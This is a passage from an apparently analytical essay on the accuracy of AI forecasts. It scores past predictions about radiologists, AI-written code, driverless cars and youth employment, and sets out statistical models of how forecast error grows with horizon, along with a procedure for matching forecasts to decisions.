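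Comparing the predictions with "no change" is difficult for the same reason. If partial hits count as events that didn't happen, a reader who rejected all 69 predictions would have been right 52% of the time. But some of the predictions were forecasts of no change, such as one that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm. The authors argue that always predicting nothing unusual would score well but be uninformative.

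A hit rate can still show where a forecaster's errors lie, provided the predictions are similar in difficulty. With half credit for partial hits, the authors scored 75% on products and companies in the 2018 to 2024 editions, but 38% on both geopolitics and investment, which had only four predictions each. In many of the misses, the authors expected events too early. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. This had not happened by 2019, but chips were at the centre of US export controls by 2022.

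State of AI Report grades its own predictions and publishes a reason for each verdict, so readers can check them. Some verdicts are generous. According to its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), one 2021 prediction was that small image-recognition models would match the best accuracy with a tenth of the parameters. It counted this as a hit, although the model it cited was slightly less accurate and had about a fifth of the parameters.

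Two of the predictions concerned paradigms. In 2020 the authors correctly predicted that networks based on attention, the core mechanism of the transformer, would take the lead in computer vision within a year. Predicting the spread of an existing architecture is easier than predicting a new one. In 2018 they had predicted that deep learning would stay dominant without major alternatives. They graded this a partial hit and admitted that it was unclear how to evaluate it. One of their nine open predictions reads only "AGI 2027" and will be even harder to grade.

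## Predictions of when AI would replace workers and drivers

Anyone predicting when AI will disrupt the economy has to estimate both how long it will take until AI can do the work and how much longer until employers and regulators let it. The deadlines for well-known predictions about radiologists, programmers and drivers have now passed.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton gave the advice that "People should stop training radiologists now" and made the forecast, which he called "completely obvious", that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, also separates the two. Retellings often leave out Hinton's next sentence, quoted in The New Republic, which hedged the forecast: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The deadline was therefore 2021, or 2026 at the latest.

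Hinton's forecast was about what AI would be able to do, and it has so far come closest to coming true for some routine scans. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, from August 2026, the Spanish radiologist Álvaro Palazón rates AI about level with a general radiologist on emergency X-rays of the chest, bones and joints, but below a specialist. He says it creates more work than it saves, partly because it can mistake a nipple for a possible tumour. One doctor's opinion can't settle the question, and Hinton never said which radiologists or scans he meant, but an AI that only equals a general radiologist on simple X-rays is not "better than radiologists".

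The advice did worse, as the number of US radiologists grew 17% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, according to AI Forecast Ledger. *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the US government expects radiology employment to grow another 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez). High pay alongside growing numbers suggests hospitals still want more radiologists than they can find.

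Closing the training programmes in 2016 would also have taken until about 2021 to start reducing the supply of radiologists, because they train for at least five years after medical school in the United States. The New Republic's writer was in the third year of college when Hinton spoke and was still training as a doctor about eight years later. People who qualified in 2021 could expect to work until the 2050s, and would have worked for 14 years even if AI replaced them in 2035. The advice therefore made sense only if AI was adopted quickly as well as being capable of the work.

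Radiologists have been slow to adopt AI, although many products are available. US regulators had approved 1,357 AI medical devices by early 2026, including 1,041 for radiology, according to Eadicicco. Yet only around 30% of US radiologists used AI in their routine work in 2025, according to Issue Number One (2026). They mostly use it to find urgent scans, sharpen images and help with reports, and still make the diagnoses themselves. European Union law requires a radiologist to supervise AI.

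In May 2025 Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly in his prediction about radiologists, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. Two months later, in a session recorded in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said he had been off by roughly a factor of three and partly blamed the conservatism of medicine. That is a pace ratio of about one third, which would move the predicted date from 2021 to 2031.

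In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (June 2026), he gave two more reasons. He had misunderstood the job because he was picturing a former student, a radiologist who only read scans and avoided talking to people. He had also overlooked that doctors order more scans when scans get cheaper. For example, if AI lets each radiologist read 30% more scans and doctors order 50% more, hospitals need 1.5/1.3, or about 1.15, times as many radiologists.

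This second reason probably explains little of the growth so far, though it may matter in future. Most radiologists did not use AI routinely, so it can't have made scans much cheaper. Radiology Business' *Neiman Institute highlights key policy issues and solutions in radiology* attributes the rising number of scans to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests to protect themselves from lawsuits, and to more orders from non-physician staff.

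Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. He gave no new date in that interview, so nobody can score the revised forecast.

### The share of code that AI writes

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a prediction with a much shorter horizon. He expected a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months", or between June and September 2025, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it.

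He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. About seven months later, the AI safety group Redwood Research checked the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. Anthropic gave its own measurement in *When AI builds itself* and a later one in the filing for its stock-market listing, which Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) describes. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports Google's figure. DX, which sells tools for measuring programmers' productivity, covers other companies in surveys such as *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026).

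| Whose code | What counts | Date | AI's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lines merged into shared code | October 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| Anthropic | The same, plus scripts used once | October 2025 | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Redwood Research |
| Anthropic | Lines merged into shared code | May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | "Contributions", undefined | September 2026 | Over 90% | Infobae |
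| Google | New code | 2026 | 75% | TechSpot |
| 266 companies | Merged code, by developers' estimates | Late 2025 | 22% | DX |
| Over 500 companies | Code, by developers' estimates | Spring 2026 | 52% | DX |

If Amodei meant all professional programming, he was far off, since AI's share was still under a quarter just after the deadline. If he meant Anthropic's merged code, he was also wrong, but by less. He might be right only if throwaway scripts are counted. AI Forecast Ledger records the prediction as a miss. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), written a year after the prediction, is more lenient and says his remarks were mainly too facile.

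Redwood Research interprets Amodei's "three to six months" as a median of four and a half months, with roughly a 65% chance by the sixth month. This gives a Brier score of 0.65², or 0.42, for Anthropic's own code. If Anthropic's "contributions" are what Amodei had in mind, the company passed 90% by September 2026, 18 months after the forecast, so progress was at least a third as fast as his six-month limit implied.

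Anthropic's leaders claimed a higher share of code written by Claude than the company measured. In October 2025 Amodei called the prediction "absolutely true" within the company, then said it applied to many teams but not uniformly. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads the company's programming agent, said the share was "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026). Four months later, Anthropic measured it at over 80%. The company explains that its leaders had included scripts and experimental code, while the measurement covers only merged lines it can trace to Claude. Other software generated some of the lines it can't trace.

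Other organisations seem to be several months behind. Anthropic reached about half in October 2025, and the average company in DX's survey did so in the second quarter of 2026. This gap is approximate. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) warns that developers probably report how much work they give to AI rather than how much code it produces. The median set of changes submitted for review also grew from 44 lines to 72 in a year. If AI uses more lines than a person would for the same job, counting lines exaggerates its share of the work.

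AI's share of all the world's code is even less certain. Anthropic notes that GitHub, the largest site for storing code, received about a billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. If people kept making a billion a year and AI made the rest, AI's share would be about 93%. But in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched public code and detected only about 320,000 commits a month by AI agents.

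That count is a lower bound, because many agents leave no trace. The pair linked 850,157 commits to Claude Code by combining two methods, but searching only for Claude Code's own account would have found 28,154 of them. GitHub's total may also include a lot of private code that their search could not reach. A forecast about "the code" may therefore be impossible to settle, even long after its deadline, if it doesn't specify whose code to count or how to count it.

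### More AI code without fewer programmers

In the talk where he made his prediction, Amodei also said that programmers would still have to decide what to build and check that the design was secure, so the prediction is less clearly a forecast of job losses than it sounds. *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that he later argued a company whose AI writes 90% of its code may need just as many engineers, or more.

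AI's share of code can reach 90% without anyone writing less, if total code grows tenfold. Anthropic's daily code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was over 45 times its 2024 level, when people wrote nearly all of it. If each engineer still wrote as much as in 2024 and AI supplied the rest, AI's share would be 44/45, or 98%. Some engineers have in fact stopped writing code, but Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026.

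AI can also write a large share of code while adding little to output. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) studied 160,097 developers using a program trained to recognise AI-written code. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, a figure that the researchers' institute, Complexity Science Hub, dates to the end of 2024, and that this raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%.

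Programmers can thus adopt AI quickly without losing their jobs. To forecast when AI will disrupt employment, someone has to estimate how much more software customers will buy as it gets cheaper, and the share of code written by AI doesn't measure that.

### The bet on driverless cars

In November 2010 the journalist Timothy B. Lee bet the writer Ryan Avent $500 about whether Avent's infant daughter would need to learn to drive. *A Bet* (Lee, 2010) set the deadline at her 16th birthday in 2026. Avent thought that by then someone without a licence could legally get into a self-driving car in Washington, DC, give it an address in Philadelphia, "take a nap, and wake up at her destination 3-4 hours later".

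The terms were unusually careful. The car had to be generally available, not a prototype or part of a limited trial, though a taxi would count. Nobody could help guide it, on board or remotely. The two men named a judge in advance, and the judge added that the nap would no longer be required if drugs or implants had made sleep impossible by 2026.

The bet ended in March 2026, and Lee won. By then the public could take robotaxis in several American cities. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had opened such a service in Phoenix in 2020. But robotaxis operated only within particular metropolitan areas, and nobody could buy a driverless ride from Washington to Philadelphia. That trip also passes through Maryland and Delaware, so the car would have to be legal in four jurisdictions.

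The route decided the outcome, as an early commenter in 2010 had suggested it might. Avent would probably have won a bet on a trip across Phoenix, unless the judge objected to Waymo's remote staff, who advise cars in ambiguous situations. Robotaxis also still need people for some simple jobs. According to Observer, Waymo pays delivery drivers to close doors that passengers leave open.

Lee was right about the long journey between cities in the bet, but his wider forecast was too pessimistic about short trips within cities. He doubted that self-driving cars would be available to consumers before the 2030s. If taxis count, as they did in the bet, such cars were available at least ten years earlier. Lee also guessed that an authoritarian Asian country such as China or Singapore would deploy them first, but one of the earliest public services without drivers opened in Arizona.

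He argued mainly that the technical and legal problems would have to be solved one after the other. He thought sixteen years might be enough for either alone. If each took ten years, solving them in sequence would take twenty years instead of ten. In practice, the technical and legal work partly overlapped. Nevada passed a law on self-driving cars in 2011, long before the cars were ready, but companies and regulators still had to extend the service city by city after it worked in Phoenix.

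The wager is a weak test of the two men's forecasting skill. At even odds, each only had to think he was more likely than not to win. The same $500 would have changed hands whether Lee gave Avent's side a 49% chance or a 5% chance.

### Young workers

Lee and Avent could agree on a birthday as the deadline and a journey as the test. No comparable event marks when AI has replaced workers, and the 2026 evidence on young workers shows that a disruption is hard to date even afterwards.

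*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics (2026) reported that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

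A forecaster who predicted in 2022 that AI would reduce young people's employment by 2026 could cite the first study as support, while a critic could cite the other two against the prediction. The studies cover different countries and measure different things, and each measure can give a different date for the same disruption.

A gap between two groups doesn't show how many jobs disappeared. If employment in less exposed jobs rose by 10% from the same starting point, an 11% fall in exposed jobs would produce a 19% gap, because 0.89/1.10 is 0.81. If employment in less exposed jobs did not change, exposed jobs would have to fall by 19% to produce the same gap.

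Hiring falls before headcount does. Suppose an employer has 1,000 workers, and 100 leave and 100 join each year. If it hires 20% fewer people, it has 980 workers after a year, a 2% fall that is easy to miss among other changes. If fewer people also leave, headcount may not fall at all. The French results are therefore consistent with each other, but a grader using hiring would date the disruption to late 2022, while one using headcount would say it has not happened.

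The starting date doesn't identify the cause either. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, central banks were raising interest rates and technology companies were ending the rapid hiring of the pandemic. Three years later, AI wrote only about 22% of merged code at DX's companies. If hiring of programmers fell soon after ChatGPT appeared, employers were either acting on what they expected AI to do or responding to something else.

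Comparing jobs exposed to AI with other jobs should remove causes that affect both, such as interest rates, which is why the Canadian finding counts against AI as the main explanation. But the comparison can also hide an effect of AI. If graduates who can't find programming work because of AI apply for jobs in shops and offices, they make it harder for other young people to get hired there, and AI would have reduced opportunities in both groups.

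General unemployment figures can't separate these explanations. Recent US graduates had an unemployment rate of 5.7% in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 4.4% for all workers, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures cited by Observer. That difference covers graduates of every subject and could have many causes. To work out when AI affected hiring, researchers would have to estimate how many young people employers would have hired without it. A better estimate could move the date by years or show no effect.

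## How error grows with distance, and how to choose a horizon

Hinton's five-year forecast about radiologists and Amodei's six-month forecast about code may both have been too early by a factor of about three, which would mean an error of years for Hinton and months for Amodei. But two forecasts about different events can't show how error depends on the forecast horizon. That requires many forecasts made by the same method at many horizons, and the best collection of them comes from outside AI.

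### Noise and slope

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer. From each past date, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead by extending the average change over the previous five years. They then compared these 6,391 forecasts with actual costs.

In their basic model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed average amount, the slope, plus random noise. The noise accumulates, because a bad year leaves the cost permanently higher than it would have been. Suppose a year's noise has standard deviation K and the forecaster has observed m yearly changes. The expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is then:

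K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term is the noise that builds up over τ years. The second comes from error in the estimated slope. That error has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies it by τ. The table uses five years of data. Its last two columns use the figures for transistors, whose price fell by about 39% a year, with K at 0.24.

| Years ahead (τ) | Noise (τ) | Slope (τ²/5) | Sum | Typical error in price | Typical error in timing |
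|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | Factor of 1.3 | 6 months |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | Factor of 2.1 | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | Factor of 3.7 | 2.6 years |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 100 | Factor of 11 | 4.8 years |

The two terms are equal when τ = m. When a forecast looks further ahead than its data reach back, a wrong slope therefore adds more to the expected error than chance variation does, as Cotra found with her growth rate for algorithms in Bio Anchors.

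Real errors were larger than those in the table. A forecaster has to estimate K from the same few years of data, which multiplies the expected squared error, relative to the estimated noise, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 2 when m is 5. The observed squared errors were about double that, because one year's noise tends to carry over into the next. Errors kept falling as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record to 16 years.

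Technologies that improved faster were also noisier. On average, a year's noise was about three quarters of a year's progress, plus a small constant. Dividing the forecast error by the yearly rate of progress gives a typical timing error of at least four years for a ten-year forecast, whether the technology improves quickly or slowly. Rapid progress therefore does not by itself make the date more uncertain, even though it makes the quantity being forecast much more uncertain.

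These figures probably understate the error in AI forecasts. None of the 53 technologies is an AI system, and most are chemicals. Farmer and Lafond also started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop.

Forecasting progress from a variable other than time may not reduce error much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared time trends with Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production rises. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. AI forecasts based on time and on computing power could also err together, so their agreement is only modest evidence that either is right.

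### After a trend break

A trend break reduces the usable m, because the older data follow a different slope. The METR time horizon has about seven years of history, but the faster trend since 2024 has only about three. Cutting m from seven to three raises the sum in the formula from 1.1 to 1.3 for a one-year forecast and from 24 to 43 for a ten-year forecast. With three years of data, a forecast 3.8 years ahead is as uncertain as a five-year forecast with seven years of data.

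Frequent model releases don't solve this problem. In Farmer and Lafond's basic model, the estimated slope depends only on the first and last observations, so thirty releases over three years give no more precise an estimate than one release a year would. Extra releases do help average out measurement errors, estimate the noise, and confirm a break in the trend. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the first evidence for the faster trend rested on only six data points, and METR's 2026 update then supported that trend.

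It can be better to keep some data from before a break in a series than to discard it all. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that the old data bias the forecast but also make it less erratic, sometimes by enough to outweigh the bias. A forecaster should keep more of the old data if the break was small or recent, or if the series became noisier at the break.

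The trade-off is simple if only the slope changed. With n₁ years of data before the break and n₂ years after it, pooling everything beats using only the recent data when the two slopes differ by less than:

K × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With four years before the break and one after, the limit is 1.1K. Three years later it has fallen to 0.7K. A weighted average of the two slopes does better than either extreme, and the best weight on the old one is:

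(K²/n₂) / (d² + K²/n₁ + K²/n₂)

Here d is the difference between the slopes. In early 2025, Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. With five years of the old trend and one of the new, equal weights are right if d is about 0.9K. If d and K stayed the same, the right weight on the old slope would fall to a quarter by late 2026, when the new trend was three years old. Todd's halfway forecast was therefore defensible as a single best guess when he made it, but its equal weights would soon be out of date.

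In practice, nobody knows the size of the break or its exact date. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest trying records of different lengths and keeping the one that best predicts the most recent data, or averaging the forecasts from several. Averaging doesn't require an estimate of when the break happened. But their theory assumes that no further break will occur before the forecast date, which becomes less plausible as the horizon grows.

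### The chance of crossing a paradigm shift

If paradigm shifts arrive independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of none within h years is exp(−λh). The estimate of λ depends on which changes we count as shifts. Alexander's list gives one every four years since 2010 if changes of training method count, and one every 19 years since 1950 if they don't.

| Chance of no shift within | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
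|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every 4 years (training methods included) | 78% | 47% | 29% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| One every 19 years (architecture or larger) | 95% | 85% | 77% | 59% | 21% |

These figures are calculated as if we knew the rate, so they understate the chance of a long quiet period. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4 shifts a year. The average is still one shift every four years, and the chance of a quiet year is still about 79%. But the chance of a quiet decade rises from 8% to 19%, because the rate may be the lower one.

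A shift invalidates a forecast only if the forecast depends on what changed. Pachocki expects new abilities once OpenAI's models reach a certain pretraining loss, and that forecast would lose its meaning if developers stopped training models to predict text. The survey question about proving publishable theorems would still make sense, because it does not mention a method. Forecasts of an overall trend can also remain useful after a shift. Farmer and Lafond's data contain several clear trend breaks, and their measured errors include the effects of those breaks. They concluded that such breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible.

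The evidence on whether technical shifts break AI trends is mixed. Much of the transformer's advantage may have arrived as a smooth curve, while the move to reasoning models in 2024 coincided with a bend in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose shifts come every four years on average and half of them break the trend. The hazard rate is then 0.125 a year, and the trend has an 88% chance of lasting one year, 69% of lasting three and 29% of lasting ten. The true chances are lower, since trends can also break for other reasons, such as a surge in spending.

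### What the long-range records show

All these calculations assume a model of how things change. There is little direct evidence of how well people make long-range forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser looked for some in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Open Philanthropy, 2019) and concluded that he could learn little from past exercises, because forecasters had rarely stated probabilities and graders usually had no baseline for comparison. Many predictions were also too vague to grade, such as one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988.

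Muehlhauser then commissioned a study of at least 400 old forecasts, but they were hard to grade. For example, a 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close. The study counted the forecast as a miss because it treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, and the share had already reached 55% in 1985.

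The best data come from Philip Tetlock's work on political experts. The experts' probabilities explained about 16% of the variation in outcomes on forecasts of one or two years, and about 13% on longer forecasts, mostly of three to five years. Muehlhauser found that accuracy declined less than is suggested by the common summary that it falls towards chance about five years out.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts made up to 25 years ahead. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 forecast which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast where borders would change. Each extra year added 0.002 to the Brier score on the nuclear questions and 0.005 on the border questions, or about 0.04 and 0.10 between 5 years and 25.

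Some of that increase would have occurred even if the forecasters' judgement had stayed equally good. More events happen over a longer period, and the Brier score is harsher when outcomes are less lopsided. Someone who knew only how often borders change would score 0.05 if 5% of them changed, but 0.17 at the actual 25-year rate of 23%. A better test is how often forecasters gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not, where 50% is guessing. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, report these results:

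| Questions and forecasters | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 98% | 97% |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 93% | 89% |
| Border changes | 86% | 75% |

Specialists ranked nuclear risks almost as well over 25 years as over five. But the researchers had deliberately chosen slow-moving subjects, and the groups were small. Only 15 of the 47 forecasters counted as nuclear specialists.

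Tetlock and colleagues take up a suggestion by the political scientist Daniel Treisman that the subjects differed because a country needs certain known means and motives to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many unrelated reasons. By the same reasoning, forecasts about AI's inputs should stay accurate for longer than forecasts about its effects on jobs. Bio Anchors only partly supports this, because Cotra was roughly right about spending and hardware prices but badly wrong about algorithms, which are also an input.

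On forecasting websites, long-range predictions seem to be no less accurate than short-range ones. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav analysed over 90,000 forecasts from Metaculus and a similar site, PredictionBook. On PredictionBook, questions that took longer to resolve had slightly better Brier scores (a correlation of −0.05). On Metaculus, the correlation was −0.01, indistinguishable from zero.

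When niplav compared forecasts on the same question, earlier ones were generally less accurate, as one would expect. A site can still have a good average on long questions, probably because people ask about population or the climate over decades, but about elections and markets over months. Niplav did not test this explanation directly, but if it is right, that average is weak evidence of how far ahead the site's users can forecast.

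The sites also have few long forecasts. More than three quarters of the forecasts in niplav's data looked less than a year ahead, and *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight questions on which the crowd's forecast could be scored five years before the answer. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found some evidence that users of both sites gave too much probability to "yes", and more so the further away the answer was. Lowering every probability to correct for this would be a mistake in AI, where "yes" often means that a benchmark score passed some threshold and forecasters have often underestimated progress.

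### When the measure changes

Measures of AI don't keep the same meaning for ten years, whereas a price in dollars roughly does. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* audits the public evidence on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Forecasting ability from computing power requires both figures for the same systems, but only seven of the 62 had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.

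Few systems have both a training compute figure and a METR time horizon. Training compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026, because their developers tend not to publish it. It was available for all 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, but none of those had a METR time horizon. The author chose the 62 systems, so the proportions don't describe the whole field, but they do show that a smooth line relating computing power to ability may rest on little evidence.

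The audit also compared seven systems that METR had measured on both the old and new versions of its tasks. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. If someone had correctly forecast four doublings on the old version, a grader who used the new version without adjusting would find 4.8 and report a pace ratio of 1.2. The adjustment is itself uncertain because it is based on only seven systems, and the interval for the conversion runs from 1.02 to 1.39.

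Even with the same tasks, changes in the analysis can alter the trend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent models' results by up to 20% and earlier models' results by less. At one doubling every 131 days, a 20% cut equals about six weeks of progress. Because the correction lowers recent results more than earlier ones, it also reduces the slope of the trend, so its effect on a forecast date grows with the forecast horizon.

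A second source of measurements would help catch such errors, but 52 of the 71 results in the audit came from METR. Dozens of points on a forecaster's graph can therefore share one mistake, which the usual error bars won't show. This reliance on one source is a weakness of the field rather than of METR, whose openness about its corrections made the audit possible.

### Short horizons and long decisions

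The evidence so far favours short forecasts. With five years of data, the expected squared error is 25 times as large for a ten-year forecast as for a one-year forecast. The training method will probably last a year but probably not ten. Forecasters also get ten rounds of feedback in a decade if they forecast one year ahead, but only one if they forecast ten years ahead, and by then the measure they used will probably no longer exist.

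But many decisions require long forecasts. Legislators may take years to pass a law, and it may stay in force for decades. A power company that wants a new plant in the 2030s has to start planning now. A student who chooses radiology in 2026 won't finish training until the 2030s, and needs some view of that decade and beyond. Even a student who ignores AI is in effect forecasting that it will change nothing.

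Sarma and colleagues recommend using long forecasts to plan for several possible futures rather than to pick the most likely date. They compare this to military planning, in which officials prepare for an attack they consider unlikely if it would be serious enough. This approach makes sense when preparation takes few resources. Otherwise, planners still need probabilities, because they can't prepare for everything.

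### A procedure

The forecast horizon should come from the decision, and the method from the forecast horizon.

1. **Work out when the decision takes effect and how long it binds.** A five-year training programme followed by a thirty-year career needs a forecast for years 5 to 35. A software subscription that the buyer can cancel each month needs one for the next month or two.
2. **Name the event and the measure.** The forecast should give the version of the benchmark, the tools and computing power that the model may use, and a substitute measure in case the first one reaches its ceiling. Unless the decision depends on a particular method, the forecast shouldn't either.
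3. **Check how far the data reach.** Count the years since the last trend break, not the number of models. If the decision lies further ahead than that, use several slopes instead of one.
4. **Allow for a shift.** Choose the level that matters, estimate the chance of a shift before the target date, and make a separate forecast for each case instead of averaging them.
5. **Check that the short and long probabilities fit together.** Tetlock and colleagues note that people often underestimate how risk accumulates. A 10% chance in each five-year period comes to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, over 25 years. Anyone who says 10% for five years and 15% for 25 needs a reason to think the danger will fade.
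6. **Split the decision.** Commit now only to the steps that have to start now, and leave the rest for later checkpoints.
7. **Set the checkpoints in advance.** For each one, write down the expected value, the range and what would change the plan. The early checkpoints also give the long forecast a provisional score.

Making a decision in stages can greatly reduce the forecast error behind its most expensive part. Suppose a power plant takes five years to build, and the company has five years of data on demand. For a forecast of demand when the plant opens, the sum in the error formula is 5 + 25/5, or 10. If the company spends the first two years on permits and a grid connection, which cost relatively little, it can order the expensive equipment after that. It will then have seven years of data and need to forecast only three years ahead, so the sum falls to 3 + 9/7, or about 4.3. The gain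 disappears if the equipment takes five years to arrive.

Checkpoints are useful only if the forecaster knows how much to change after a miss. Suppose a five-year forecast rests on m years of data, and after one year the result differs from the forecast by e. In Farmer and Lafond's basic model, the starting level moves by e and the estimated slope by e/(m + 1), with four years still to go. The five-year forecast should therefore move by:

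e × (1 + 4/(m + 1))

With five years of data, this is 1.67e. If a quantity was supposed to double every year but grew by only half a doubling in the first year, the forecast for year five falls from 5 doublings to about 4.2. Stretching the whole calendar to match the pace ratio of 0.5 would cut it to 2.5. The formula gives the same answer when m is zero, so stretching the calendar suits a scenario whose speed isn't based on past data, but it changes the forecast too much when there is a long record. If the miss comes from a trend break, however, the old record should get less weight and the forecast should move further.

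The checkpoints must be frequent enough to leave time to act. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly reviews will be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s. They suggest reconsidering any plan based on slow progress once AI can complete multiweek software projects alone, or once it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Both are sensible signals, but outsiders would struggle to detect either, because METR's tests can't reliably measure such long tasks and companies keep most of their research data private.

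They also suggest that adjustments for workers can wait for observed effects on the labour market. That is reasonable for unemployment benefits, which a government can change fairly quickly, but less so for training programmes that last five years. A government that waits has to name the statistic that will trigger action, since hiring and headcount can show different trends, as they did in France.
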